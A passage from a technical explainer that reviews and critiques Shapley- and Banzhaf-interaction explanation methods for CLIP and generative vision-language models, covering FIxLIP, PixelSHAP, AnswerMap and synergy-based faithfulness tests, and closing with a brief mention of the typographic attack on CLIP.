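Σ p^|M| (1 − p)^(n − |M|) (f(M) − g(M))²

where |M| is the number of visible tokens. At p = 0.5 every mask counts equally. At p = 0.7 a typical mask keeps 70 per cent of the tokens, and at p = 0.3 it hides 70 per cent. Higher values therefore give the lightly masked inputs that Baniecki and colleagues prefer.

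FIxLIP hides words by blocking attention to them, and hides patches by setting their pixel values to zero after normalisation. It always keeps the markers at the start and end of the text. It explains the similarity multiplied by a constant, about 100, that CLIP learned in training.

Mathematicians call the fitted pair values weighted Banzhaf interactions, after John Banzhaf, who analysed weighted voting in the 1960s. FIxLIP can also compute a pairwise version of Shapley values, but Baniecki and colleagues prefer the Banzhaf version for two reasons. It lets users choose p, which sets how much of the input the masks usually keep. It also treats every token independently, so a program can draw the image and text masks separately, which makes the calculation much faster. Nobody knows whether the Shapley weights can be separated this way.

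Pair values can be folded back into one attribution per token:

attribution of i = eᵢ + p Σ eᵢⱼ

FIxLIP multiplies each pair value by p because the other token in the pair is visible only with probability p. In model A, the dog region gets 0.8p, which is 0.4 at p = 0.5 and 0.56 at p = 0.7. FIxLIP can then draw an ordinary heatmap, but the heatmap no longer shows which word a patch goes with.

Folded attributions also lack SHAP's local accuracy. At p = 0.7, those for model A add up to 1.22, although the complete input scores only 0.9 higher than the empty one. Readers used to SHAP could easily mistake them for shares of the output.

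### A million comparisons from two thousand encodings

FIxLIP needs far fewer encodings than ordinary sampling because CLIP encodes image and text separately. It draws m masks for the image and m for the text, encodes each masked input once, and compares every image vector with every text vector. With m = 1,000, it gets a million similarities from 1,000 image encodings and 1,000 text encodings. Ordinary sampling would have to encode a million masked images and a million masked captions to get as many.

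The million similarities are less informative than a million independent ones, because each masked photograph appears in a thousand of them. Baniecki and colleagues proved that the estimated error of the fit is still correct on average, and that its variance is at least that of m² independent comparisons and at most about that of m/2. For m = 1,000, the sample is therefore as informative as between about 500 and a million independent comparisons. Short captions also limit the sample, since an eight-word caption has only 256 possible masks.

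On SigLIP-2, a newer dual encoder from Google, the trick made the queries more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about five times faster. The experiments used about 2.1 million similarities per explanation for Banzhaf interactions and 131,000 for Shapley interactions, and the two kinds took roughly the same time.

This shortcut requires a dual encoder. LXMERT and LLaVA would have to process every combination of masked picture and masked text from the beginning. The shortcut also needs the two vectors, so it wouldn't work with a service that returns only the final similarity. Blocking attention to a word also requires more access than most commercial services give, though Baniecki and colleagues mention deleting the word as an alternative.

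The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP divides a picture into 49 patches, which gives 2,346 pairs with 20 text tokens. ViT-B/16 uses 196 patches, which gives 25,425 pairs with 30 text tokens. Each pair adds an unknown to the least-squares fit.

FIxLIP therefore filters the pairs for larger models. One option is to keep only the 5,880 pairs that link a patch with a text token. By default, FIxLIP first calculates single attributions, keeps the 72 tokens with the largest absolute values, and fits only the 2,556 pairs among them. Under the paper's rule for dividing the 72 places, ten would go to text tokens and 62 to patches.

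The default filter can discard the pairs that FIxLIP is meant to find. In model C of the dog example, which scores 1 if the dog region and the word are both visible or both hidden, their pair value is 2. Yet at p = 0.5 each has a single attribution of zero, so both would rank last. At p = 0.7 each gets 0.4, and the filter would probably keep them. Such complete cancellation must be rare in real captions, but partial cancellation could still lower a token's rank enough for the filter to drop it.

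### Four photographs in one picture

Baniecki and colleagues tested whether pair values connect words with the right objects. They combined four ImageNet photographs into one picture, for example of a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, and paired it with text that named one to four of the objects. They then measured the share of the total absolute pair value that had the correct sign, which is positive between a word and its own object and negative between a word and the other photographs.

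The table shows average scores over 500 inputs for CLIP ViT-B/32. Grad-ECLIP uses the network's gradients to produce one number per token. Möller and colleagues' 2025 method uses second derivatives to produce values for pairs of tokens.

| Explanation | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
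| Möller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Single attributions get worse with every added word because they produce only one map for all the words. If the map marks all four objects equally, only a quarter of the picture is marked correctly for each word. Baniecki and colleagues call the test a sanity check, which seems fair because it confirms a limit that follows from using one map for all the words.

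The FIxLIP paper gives 0.25 as the score of a random baseline. That is correct for a map whose values are all positive, but pair values with random signs would score about 0.5. FIxLIP's score of 0.85 is still well above chance, though by less than the published baseline suggests.

Banzhaf and Shapley interactions were about equally accurate in the results. On ViT-B/32, the Shapley version scored the same or very slightly higher. On ViT-B/16, with four objects named, Banzhaf interactions scored 0.81 at p = 0.5 and 0.78 at p = 0.7, while Shapley interactions scored 0.79. The reasons to prefer the Banzhaf version are its speed and the control it gives over the masks.

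### Insertion and deletion with pairs

The second set of experiments used 1,000 captioned photographs from MS COCO. An insertion test for single attributions adds tokens one by one in a fixed order. With pair values, the best set of 20 tokens may not contain the best set of 19, so FIxLIP searches for a new set at each size, greedily adding whichever token improves the predicted score most. The measure is the area between the insertion and deletion curves, and a larger area is better.

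FIxLIP beat Grad-ECLIP and Möller and colleagues' method on this measure. For example, one of its masks hid the faces of a smiling man and a child but kept "man", "child" and "smiling" in the caption, and CLIP's similarity fell below its value for an empty picture and caption. A ranking of individual attributions would be unlikely to find this combination, because the faces and the words describing them would all rank high and be removed together.

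As expected, p = 0.7 gave the best explanations when less than half of the input was missing, and p = 0.3 did better when more was missing. Faithfulness fell for models with more patches.

These tests suit FIxLIP because they hide tokens in the same way as its fitting does, and because the gradient methods were not designed to predict the score of a masked input. Another comparison, which ranked random masks by predicted and by actual similarity, suits it for the same reasons. Rival attribution methods reached a rank correlation of only about 0.5, but FIxLIP is fitted to do well on such masks. The photographs were the 1,000 that CLIP matched most strongly with their captions, so the results provide little evidence about mismatched or borderline pairs.

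A single explanation can still give reason to suspect a flaw in the model. In one photograph with parking meters, the strongest pair linked the word "doll" in the caption with a patch that showed the printed word "dollar". Baniecki and colleagues comment that the model could be right for the wrong reasons. Covering the printed word or replacing it with another would test this.

### CLIP and SigLIP-2

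FIxLIP needs no gradients, so it can compare different encoders with the same procedure. In the four-photograph test on ViT-B/32 models, SigLIP-2 scored 0.90 with one object named and 0.89 with four, while CLIP scored 0.83 and 0.85. On ViT-B/16 models, SigLIP-2 scored 0.86 and 0.87, and CLIP scored 0.81 and 0.82.

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that cross-modal interactions explain SigLIP-2 more faithfully than CLIP. But SigLIP-2 may score higher because it connects words with objects more reliably, or because it is less easily confused by a picture made of four photographs. The score does not separate the quality of the explanation from the quality of the model. The researchers also left out games with a goldfish or an iPod for the SigLIP models, because the tokenizer splits these names, so CLIP and the SigLIP models may not have been tested in quite the same way.

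The advantage did not appear at the larger ViT-L/16 size, where SigLIP-2 scored 0.80 and 0.85, nearly the same as the original SigLIP's 0.81 and 0.84. The test included no CLIP model of that size.

### Other ways to obtain pair values

Möller and colleagues' method computes its pair values from the network's internals, so it is not model-agnostic. According to Baniecki and colleagues, it covers only pairs of a patch and a word, leaving out the effects of single patches and words and of pairs within the picture or the caption. This probably explains its mixed results. The four-photograph test uses only patch-word pairs, and the method led there when two or more objects were named. Predicting the score of a masked input also requires the missing effects. The method's software ran out of memory on ViT-B/16 for captions longer than 24 tokens.

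MultiSHAP, from August 2025, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It measures the interaction between each patch and each word with the same four queries, repeats this with different sets of other tokens visible, and averages the results. It replaces hidden patches with zeros and hidden words with a mask token. Because it doesn't rely on separate encoders, it also works on fusion encoders such as ViLT, which answers questions about pictures. One explanation with 128 random sets took 70 seconds on a laptop.

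The name *MultiSHAP* suggests Shapley interactions, which give every size of set the same total weight. But the printed algorithm draws sets uniformly and takes a plain average, which gives Banzhaf interactions at p = 0.5. *MultiSHAP* also mentions sampling by set size, so the software may differ from the printed algorithm.

MultiSHAP summarises each explanation by the share of the total absolute interaction that is positive. This share ranges from 0.41 to 0.62 in its ten published examples. It was 0.41 when ViLT correctly answered "No" to "Are both dogs white?", and 0.62 when ViLT wrongly answered "orange" when asked about the white top of a bottle. The paper calls the first case helpful suppression and the second harmful synergy. Applying those labels requires knowing whether the answer was right, so the share cannot be used to detect mistakes. Sampling noise would also pull the share towards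 0.5, and in three of the examples the printed positive and negative parts don't add up to the printed total.

The retrieval examples are easier to interpret. Two correct captions had shares of 0.57 and 0.60, while two wrong captions had 0.47 and 0.50. The wrong captions also had negative interactions over the object they misnamed. A model that compares image and text should produce this pattern, though these are only four cases.

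*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, May 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which estimates the values with decision trees instead of FIxLIP's linear fit. It trains the trees to predict the model's output from the mask and then calculates the trees' interactions exactly.

The advantage is greatest when queries are few. For an input with 72 tokens, FIxLIP's formula has 2,629 unknowns, including the constant and the single-token values, so 1,000 independent queries cannot determine them all. Trees can work with fewer queries because they assign zero to any pair of tokens that never appear on the same branch.

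ProxySHAP's explanations did better than FIxLIP's linear fit in the insertion and deletion tests on 200 photographs and captions from MS COCO, with between 1,000 and 100,000 runs of CLIP each. Thies and colleagues also tried correcting the trees' remaining errors with a further estimate, but for CLIP this took about ten times as long and didn't help. They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 components, because its variance grows with the number of components.

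The main comparison did not use FIxLIP's method of combining every image mask with every text mask. With this method, 1,000 runs of CLIP yield about 279,000 similarities on ViT-B/32 and 26,000 on ViT-B/16, so similarities are much less scarce. Even then, ProxySHAP was useful when there were very few runs, especially on ViT-B/16.

### Grouping words in medical captions

Rare words cause a further problem because tokenizers split them into fragments. BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, splits "saddle embolus", a blood clot in the lungs, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". FIxLIP would assign a separate value to each fragment and test captions in which "sad" appears without "dle". In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (July 2026), Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues used a grammatical parser to join such fragments with each other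 and with the words that modify them, then hid or showed each group as a whole.

For captions under ten words, grouping raised the area between the insertion and deletion curves from 0.73 to 0.79, a small gain given standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.41. For captions of more than 30 words, the original tokens did slightly better. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the tokens reflected attention to background noise. But if the model responds to that noise, a faithful explanation should include it.

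Grouping had a clearer advantage in adjusted R², which measures fit minus a penalty for each extra term. Grouping reduced long captions from more than 70 components to fewer than 15, which guaranteed a smaller penalty. According to the paper's summary, the ungrouped method failed with negative values on long captions, but this happened for only two samples.

When the researchers turned a liver scan upside down, BiomedCLIP's similarity score fell from 0.46 to 0.31, and the numbers printed on the image became the main contributors to the score. In a breast scan, an arrow pointing to a nodule contributed more than the nodule. These look like the same kind of shortcut as the snow behind the wolves. However, the paper shows only a few such cases, which don't support its claim that the model frequently relies on such marks. The parser also put "breast" and "nodule" in different groups, although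 together they describe one finding.

### Thousands of pairs, triples and the choice of p

Even 2,556 pair values are too many to read, let alone 25,425. FIxLIP therefore lets users select one token and draws a heatmap of its partners, so a ten-word caption gives ten maps. It can also display the set of tokens with the highest predicted score. Baniecki and colleagues report no user study and leave the question of whether people understand these displays to future research.

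Some effects involve three or more tokens, but FIxLIP can only represent them as pairs. In a photograph of a clock with a sign, for example, a patch showing the letter "T" and part of an "O" was strongly linked both to another patch of the same printed word and to "town" in the caption. Baniecki and colleagues suspect a three-way interaction among these tokens.

Suppose that the dog region in Model A consists of two patches, and the model adds its 0.8 only when both patches and the word "dog" are present. At p = 0.5, the best fit gives 0.4 to each of the three pairs and −0.2 to each of the three tokens alone. This explanation wrongly suggests that each half of the dog matches the word separately. It also predicts 0.9 for the complete input, where the model scores 1.0. CLIP's attention layers mix information from all visible patches, so such effects are probably common.

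ProxySHAP can calculate three-way values, but 72 tokens have 59,640 triples, which makes both the estimates and their display harder.

The choice of p matters most when such effects are present. In the example with two patches, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 changes each pair value from 0.4 to 0.56, although the model is the same. If a model has only single and pairwise effects, its pair values are the same at every p. A simple test for larger interactions is therefore to fit FIxLIP at two values of p and check whether the pair values differ by more than the sampling noise.

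Even at p = 0.7, the explanation describes CLIP's behaviour on inputs noticeably different from the original, because the masks keep about 158 of 226 tokens on average and almost never more than 180. A higher p would keep the inputs closer to the intact photograph and caption, but at p = 0.95 only one mask in 400 hides both tokens of a given pair, so the fit would need far more queries. Among the values tested, 0.7 has one practical advantage, which is that explanations fitted at 0.7 predicted CLIP's scores on masks drawn at 0.3 much better than explanations fitted at 0.3 did on masks drawn at 0.7.

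## How PixelSHAP explains answers in sentences, and how such explanations are tested

A generative vision-language model answers in text, so using LIME or SHAP requires representing each answer as a number. Given a photograph of a dog and a ball on a lawn, a model might answer "A dog is chasing a ball", but answer "A dog is running" when the ball is hidden. The explanation depends on the method used to measure the difference between these answers.

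### Hiding objects and comparing the answers

Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, measures how similar in meaning each new answer is to the original. PixelSHAP needs only a model's text output, so it also works on commercial models. The method has five steps.

1. Find the objects in the picture. GroundingDINO, an object detector, draws boxes around them, and SAM, a general segmentation model, traces their outlines.
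2. Ask the model a question about the intact picture and store the answer.
3. Hide some of the objects and ask the question again. Repeat this with other subsets.
4. Turn every answer into an embedding with a separate text model, and compute the cosine similarity between each new answer and the original.
5. Estimate each object's Shapley value from these similarities.

In an invented example with the dog and the ball, the similarity is 1 with both visible, 0.7 with only the dog, 0.5 with only the ball and 0.3 with neither. Adding the dog raises the similarity by 0.4 if the ball is hidden and by 0.5 if it is visible, so the dog gets the average, 0.45. The ball gets 0.25 by the same calculation. The two values add up to 0.7, which is the full rise from 0.3 to 1.

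PixelSHAP hides only the objects its detector finds, so it never hides the lawn. It would probably have missed the snow that the husky classifier relied on, unless the detector had marked the snow as an object.

To save queries, PixelSHAP first hides each object on its own and then adds a random sample of larger subsets. Goldshmidt cites earlier work on text, in which hiding one component at a time gave values that had a 92 per cent correlation with exact Shapley values. Hiding objects one at a time can mislead when several objects each support the same answer. Goldshmidt's motivating example is a picture of several pedestrians with the caption "A pedestrian is crossing the street". If any one of them is enough for the caption, hiding them one at a time changes nothing, and all of them appear irrelevant.

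In 2023, Cafagna and colleagues computed Shapley values for whole captions from embedding similarity, using regions from the image encoder. Goldshmidt later presented PixelSHAP as the first method of its kind for models that generate text, but what it adds to the earlier work is the use of separately detected objects and tests on commercial models.

### How often it picks the expected object

Goldshmidt built a test set from MSCOCO photographs, which come with labelled objects. GPT-4o received each picture with its list of objects, wrote a question about one of them, and named the object that someone would need to look at to answer it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which PixelSHAP ranked that object first, for each of three ways of hiding objects. The last method hides the whole box around an object but leaves any other objects inside the box visible.

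| Model | Exact outline | Whole box | Box, sparing other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6 | 58.1 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.3 | 43.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 49.8 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Always choosing the object nearest the centre of the picture was right 37.5 per cent of the time, and always choosing the largest object was right 22.7 per cent of the time. Goldshmidt reports that PixelSHAP improved on the central-object method by 23 to 30 points across models, but that range fits only GPT-4o and Gemini. The improvement was 12 and 15 points for the two open models.

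These figures measure plausibility, because the expected object reflects GPT-4o's view of the question, not evidence about what each model used. Goldshmidt concludes that the commercial models attend more precisely to relevant objects. That may be true, but less consistent wording in the open models' answers could also lower their scores.

The objects depend on the segmentation model. Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, applied Cafagna and colleagues' method to questions and photographs from visually impaired people. They compared the highlighted regions with human-drawn ones using the Jaccard index, here calculated from areas. On 50 pictures, the average for Gemma 3 4B was 0.35 with SAM and 0.45 with Grounded SAM 2, which looks for whole objects. Changing only the segmentation therefore moved the score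 by 0.1, and for this reason Azim and colleagues do not attribute the low scores to the model.

SAM cut one photograph of a bottle of food supplements into 89 segments, and the program tried only 300 of the 2⁸⁹ possible masks. It tries the masks with the highest Kernel SHAP weight first, so 178 of the 300 showed only one segment or hid only one. That left at most 122 masks for the 3,916 possible pairs of segments. Cafagna and colleagues had found this ordering much more accurate than random sampling, but their tests used at least an eighth of all possible masks.

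### Other numbers to explain

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns an answer into a number. The table compares several scalarizers, including two from their work on text-only language models.

| Number | What the user needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one word | Output probabilities | The rest of the answer |
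| Probability of the whole original answer | Output probabilities | That a differently worded answer means the same |
| Embedding similarity | Text only | A small change that reverses the meaning |
| Entailment, whether the original answer implies the new one | Text only | Lost detail |
| Probability of "yes" to a new question about part of the picture | Output probabilities | What the original answer depended on |

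The probability of a single word is the easiest number to interpret. SHAP can use it to show, for example, which region made the model write "dog". But explaining the whole sentence this way takes a separate SHAP calculation for every word, and Cafagna and colleagues object that the meaning of a sentence also depends on how its words combine. A word's probability also depends on the words before it, so after "A dog is lying on the", a model may give "grass" a high probability even with the lawn hidden.

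*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) produces heatmaps for each generated word and for the whole answer. It uses gradients with respect to the model's attention maps, so it needs access to the model's internals.

For a whole answer of ℓ tokens, Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the log probabilities:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens of the answer, x)

Here x is the altered input and yₜ is token t of the original answer. The program feeds the original answer to the model and reads the probabilities, so the model doesn't have to generate a new one. This number has a weakness: it depends on wording. If hiding a region makes the model prefer "It's a dog" to "A dog", the region appears important even though the content is the same.

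Embedding similarity handles rewording better, but an embedding model may place "There is a dog" and "There is no dog" close together because they share a subject and most of their words. Hiding the dog would then seem to matter little. An irrelevant object can also seem important if, when it is covered, the vision-language model's answer mentions the covering, which lowers the similarity.

An entailment score should drop when the dog disappears from the answer. But it stays high if the answer changes from "A dog is running" to "An animal is running", because the first sentence implies the second, even though the model can no longer identify the animal. Checking the implication in both directions fixes this, but it also counts any added detail as a change.

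Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some text-only scalarizers gave explanations very similar to those based on the model's own probabilities, depending on the model and task. This is encouraging for users of commercial services. However, the experiments used summaries and questions about written passages, and did not test how answers change when part of a picture is removed.

*AnswerMap* (2026) avoids comparing sentences by asking the model a new, yes-or-no question. It divides the picture into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the thing in question is there. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. This takes 16 queries, compared with 65 for hiding the 64 cells one at a time. The method needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and the paper includes examples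 from GPT-6-sol, a closed model.

Showing a strip alone tests whether it is enough for recognition, while hiding a cell tests whether the model needs it. Two dogs in different corners would both score highly in *AnswerMap*'s test, even if hiding either one left the answer unchanged. Multiplying rows by columns would also wrongly highlight the two empty corners where the dogs' rows and columns cross. *AnswerMap* says that its map guarantees reliance on the image, since only the content of the strips can move the highlighted area. That guarantee applies only to the map, so the model's original answer may still have come from the question alone.

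### Patches, probabilities and human choices

In *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain the probability of the whole answer. They divide the picture into 12 by 12 patches, black out random subsets 1,000 times, and record how likely the model is to give its original answer each time. They then train a small neural network to predict this probability from which patches are blacked out, and estimate Shapley values by querying that network, which takes much less computation than running the original model.

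Unlike LIME's linear surrogate, this small network can represent interactions between patches, though the heatmap cannot show them. Any errors in the network carry over into the Shapley values, and 1,000 examples are not many for learning how 144 patches interact.

To compare these heatmaps with human judgement, Zhu and colleagues asked 60 people with master's-level training in computer science or statistics whether a given object was in a picture and which three patches most influenced their answer. Participants skipped pictures where the object was absent or covered too many patches. The final dataset has 891 pictures.

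For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the method's top patch was on average 0.9 patch widths from the nearest of the three human choices. The top patch from LVLM-Interpret, an earlier tool that draws on the model's internals, was 3.6 patch widths away. With the method's top three patches, the distance fell to 0.39. Zhu and colleagues describe this as the average distance between the model's top three patches and the human ones, but their formula takes only the closest of the nine possible pairs, so two of the three patches could be on the other side of the picture without affecting the score.

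The heatmaps are perhaps most useful when the model is wrong. LLaVA wrongly answered that a picture contained no remote control, and the heatmap highlighted the wrist of the woman holding it. In another picture, it identified a car that wasn't there, and the heatmap highlighted a truck. When Zhu and colleagues asked about absent objects and the model correctly answered no, the highlighted patches were scattered, which fits the earlier point that no single region shows that something is missing.

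### Cost, varying answers and long reasoning

PixelSHAP took about 15 to 74 seconds per picture, depending mostly on how fast the model answered. Zhu and colleagues needed about 150 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters and 200 for one with 13 billion, on four graphics processors. The number of components can affect the time more than the model does. Azim and colleagues needed 288 seconds per picture with SAM's many small segments but 17 with Grounded SAM 2.

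Many models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose answers about the untouched picture have an average similarity of 0.92 to each other. PixelSHAP gives the original answer a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, so hiding an irrelevant object appears to lower the similarity by 0.08. A full Shapley calculation divides this false effect among all the objects, so with ten objects each gets 0.008. If the program hides objects only one at a time, each gets the full 0.08.

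Asking the model about the untouched picture several times would reveal this problem and would take only a few extra queries. Goldshmidt's standard errors are small, mostly below one percentage point, but they describe averages over the test set and don't show how much a single explanation would change if rerun. Using the probability of a fixed answer avoids the random choice of words, but the explanation then covers only one of the answers the model might have given.

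Models that reason at length before answering add a harder choice, which is whether to keep their original reasoning when an object is hidden. If the program keeps it and measures only the probability of the final answer, the reasoning may already contain the words "I can see a dog". Hiding the dog then has little effect on that probability, even though the model needed the picture to write those words. *AnswerMap* cites a related result from Shi and colleagues (2026), who found that models that write about checking a figure again rarely detect when someone has swapped it.

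The alternative is to let the model reason afresh for every mask. At 1,000 tokens of reasoning per mask, an explanation that uses 300 masks requires 300,000 generated tokens. The reasoning can also differ each time, which adds to the random variation. PixelSHAP's published tests don't cover this case, since all four models answer directly.

### The tennis racket test

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, argue that the usual deletion test can underrate a good explanation. They asked a model "Is there a tennis racket?" and used the human-drawn box around the racket as the explanation. Removing the patches in the box should have made the model less confident in its answer, but its confidence hardly changed, so the explanation got a very poor score.

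Ky and colleagues blame redundancy between picture and text. Many yes-or-no questions mention objects that are in the picture, so a model may answer "yes" from the question alone. Removing patches then makes little difference, whatever the order. The insertion test also fails, because the model is confident before any patch is added, so a random explanation scores as well as a perfect one.

The curve could also be flat because the player and the court are enough evidence for a racket. Another possible reason is that the test replaces patches with a heavily blurred version of the picture, which keeps the overall colours and may leave some trace of the racket. Or the model may not use the racket, in which case the box is a plausible but unfaithful explanation and its poor score is correct.

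Ky and colleagues' replacement removes the highest-ranked patches and words both separately and together. Agarwal had already listed "synergistic faithfulness" as a requirement for multimodal explanations, and they give their score the same name. At each step, they calculate

synergy = f(both removed) − f(patches removed) − f(words removed) + f(nothing removed)

where f is the probability of the model's original answer. This is the interaction formula from the earlier examples, applied to groups of patches and words. They repeat the calculation while adding patches and words to an empty input, then average the results over all steps.

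Three invented models show what the new score can and cannot do. The table compares an explanation that ranks the racket and the words "tennis racket" first with one that ranks them last. The racket and those words are assumed to make up a tiny share of the picture and question. Lower deletion scores and higher synergy scores are better.

| What the model needs to answer "yes" | Image deletion score, ranked first / last | Synergy score, ranked first / last |
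|---|---|---|
| The racket and the words together | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Only the words | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Either the racket or the words | 1 / 1 | −1 / 0 |

Both tests work for the first model. For the second, neither test distinguishes the two explanations, although the synergy score doesn't give the first explanation the lowest possible mark. For the third, where picture and text are fully redundant, the synergy score ranks the wrong explanation higher. The synergy score therefore measures whether an explanation identifies evidence that matters only in combination, which is narrower than faithfulness. It doesn't justify the box around the racket if the model could have answered from the question alone.

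The third case is probably rare, since a model is unlikely to answer "yes" without a question. The average synergy scores in Ky and colleagues' experiments were all positive, which also suggests that full redundancy was not typical.

### What the new score found

Ky and colleagues tested eight explanation methods and a random ranking on three open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using three sets of questions. The image-only and text-only tests ranked the methods in almost unrelated orders, with a rank correlation of −0.06. Ky and colleagues take this as proof that such tests are unreliable, but the rankings could also differ because a method can be good at explaining pictures and bad at explaining text.

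Some of the detailed results support their concern better. For Qwen2.5-VL on RePOPE, a set of questions about whether objects are present, they subtracted the image deletion score from the insertion score. The difference was between −0.003 and 0.007 for every method, including the random one, so the test could not distinguish the methods.

Methods based on attention had the highest synergy scores. AttnLRP, which traces the output back through the network's attention layers, averaged 0.102, and two simpler attention methods scored 0.101 and 0.099. TAM and LLaVA-CAM, both designed for vision-language models, scored 0.081. Ky and colleagues suggest that these two mostly detect prominent objects.

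But a random ranking scored 0.073, so the best method was only 0.029 better than chance. Scores for the same method typically varied by about 0.13 between inputs. The differences are statistically significant because the test sets are large, but they are little reason to trust AttnLRP's explanation of any one answer.

Ky and colleagues also compared their score on 200 inputs with the Shapley interaction index, which takes more computation, and found a rank correlation of 0.92. To make the index practical to compute, they treated the top-ranked patches as one component and the top-ranked words as another. Their own score uses the same two groups, so some of the agreement was to be expected.

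The experiments did not include LIME, SHAP or any similar method. Ky and colleagues left out MultiSHAP and FIxLIP because the number of possible masks grows exponentially, although both methods sample masks instead of trying them all. They also excluded methods that explain only the picture, because the score requires a ranking of words as well. PixelSHAP is one of these methods, so the results don't show how it would compare.

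### When a test shares the explanation's removal rule

A deletion test that uses the same removal rule as the explanation can confirm an effect that the rule itself caused.

Suppose a white van fills much of a daytime photograph, and a model answers "day". When a program paints the van black, the answer changes to "night", so the van gets a high attribution. A deletion test that also paints the van black produces the same change and gives the explanation a good score. Yet the model's original answer may not have depended on the van itself, and replacing the van with sunlit road might have changed nothing.

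Goldshmidt's results contain a milder version of this problem. One of his measures is how far the similarity falls when the program hides the top-ranked object. For GPT-4o, hiding whole boxes lowered it by 30.3 points, compared with 27.6 when he left the other objects in the box visible. But hiding whole boxes identified the expected object less often. Goldshmidt points out that whole boxes cover more of the picture, so hiding them changes the answer more. The two simple baselines show the same pattern, since hiding the largest object lowered the similarity more than hiding the central one (23.7 against 20.9 points), although the largest was much less often the expected object.

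An explanation method can score poorly even when it and the test represent missing words in the same way. In Ky and colleagues' experiments, Integrated Gradients compares the text with padding tokens, which carry no meaning, and the test replaces removed words with the same tokens. Its synergy score was only 0.089, below those of all three attention methods. The match may still have raised its score, but nobody repeated the test with a different replacement to check.

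Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by removing pixels in one way for the explanation and another for the test. They used black patches to produce their explanations, but their deletion test replaced each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The probability of the answer still fell sharply when they removed the highest-ranked 10 per cent of pixels, and hardly fell when they removed the lowest-ranked 90 per cent. The black patches alone therefore can't account for the result.

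*AnswerMap* includes a more direct check of whether a map scores better when it is made by hiding cells with the same colour the test uses. On questions about text in pictures, deleting the eight highest-valued cells of its map changed 53.4 per cent of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers with grey fill and 54.0 per cent with blur. A map made by hiding cells one at a time with grey scored 48.8 per cent in the grey test and 49.0 per cent in the blur test, so matching the test's colour gave it no visible advantage. On three other models, the two methods scored within one percentage point of each other in the grey test, and *AnswerMap*'s main benefit there is that it needs a quarter as many queries.

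## What goes on inside CLIP and LLaVA, and what the explanations show of it

An explanation's passing a deletion or insertion test is no evidence of how the model computed its output, and a short proof about CLIP shows that further queries could never fully determine how it did.

CLIP's last step compares an image vector u with a text vector v. Suppose we multiply both by the same orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. RᵀR is the identity matrix, so

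(Ru) · (Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u · v

The cosine similarity therefore stays the same for every picture and sentence, masked or not. With the same random seed, LIME, SHAP and Anchors return the same explanations for the original CLIP and the rotated one, and FIxLIP returns the same pair values. Anyone with CLIP's weights could build the rotated model by multiplying the final linear projection of each encoder by R.

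In an invented example, each vector has only two numbers, the first for dogs and the second for grass. The table shows the vectors for the photograph of the dog on the lawn and the caption "a dog" before and after a 45-degree rotation.

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.14, 0.99) |
| Caption | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Product of the first numbers | 0.6 | −0.1 |
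| Product of the second numbers | 0 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After the rotation, each coordinate mixes dog and grass. A researcher who attributed the similarity to individual coordinates would give the first one all the credit before the rotation and negative credit after it.

This proof covers the space in which CLIP compares its two vectors. It does not directly apply to neurons in earlier layers, because many networks apply a function to each neuron separately, such as setting negative values to zero, and a rotation would change the result. But we could still change those layers without changing the network's output for any input. For example, we could replace a neuron with two copies that each have half its outgoing weights, or add a dog detector whose outgoing weights are all zero. So we cannot tell from the outputs how many neurons detect a dog, or whether a particular neuron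 or circuit (a group of connected parts that does one job) exists.

Models with the same predictions therefore don't always reason in the same way, contrary to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg list. Models A and B from the dog example have equal Shapley values but give different outputs once the word "dog" is hidden, whereas no query can distinguish CLIP from its rotated copy.

The proof has limits, though, because a rotation preserves all distances and angles. Photographs that were close together stay close, and the direction that stood for dogs is rotated along with them. With enough exact similarity scores, someone could in principle reconstruct the arrangement of image and text vectors up to a rotation, although LIME and SHAP don't attempt this.

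The proof also gives most users no reason to worry. All the rotated copies of CLIP mislabel the same photographs, so someone who wants to know which ones CLIP will mislabel doesn't need to know its coordinates. Knowledge of the internals is more useful when it predicts how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

In 2021, OpenAI's researchers put a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. Researchers now call this a typographic attack.

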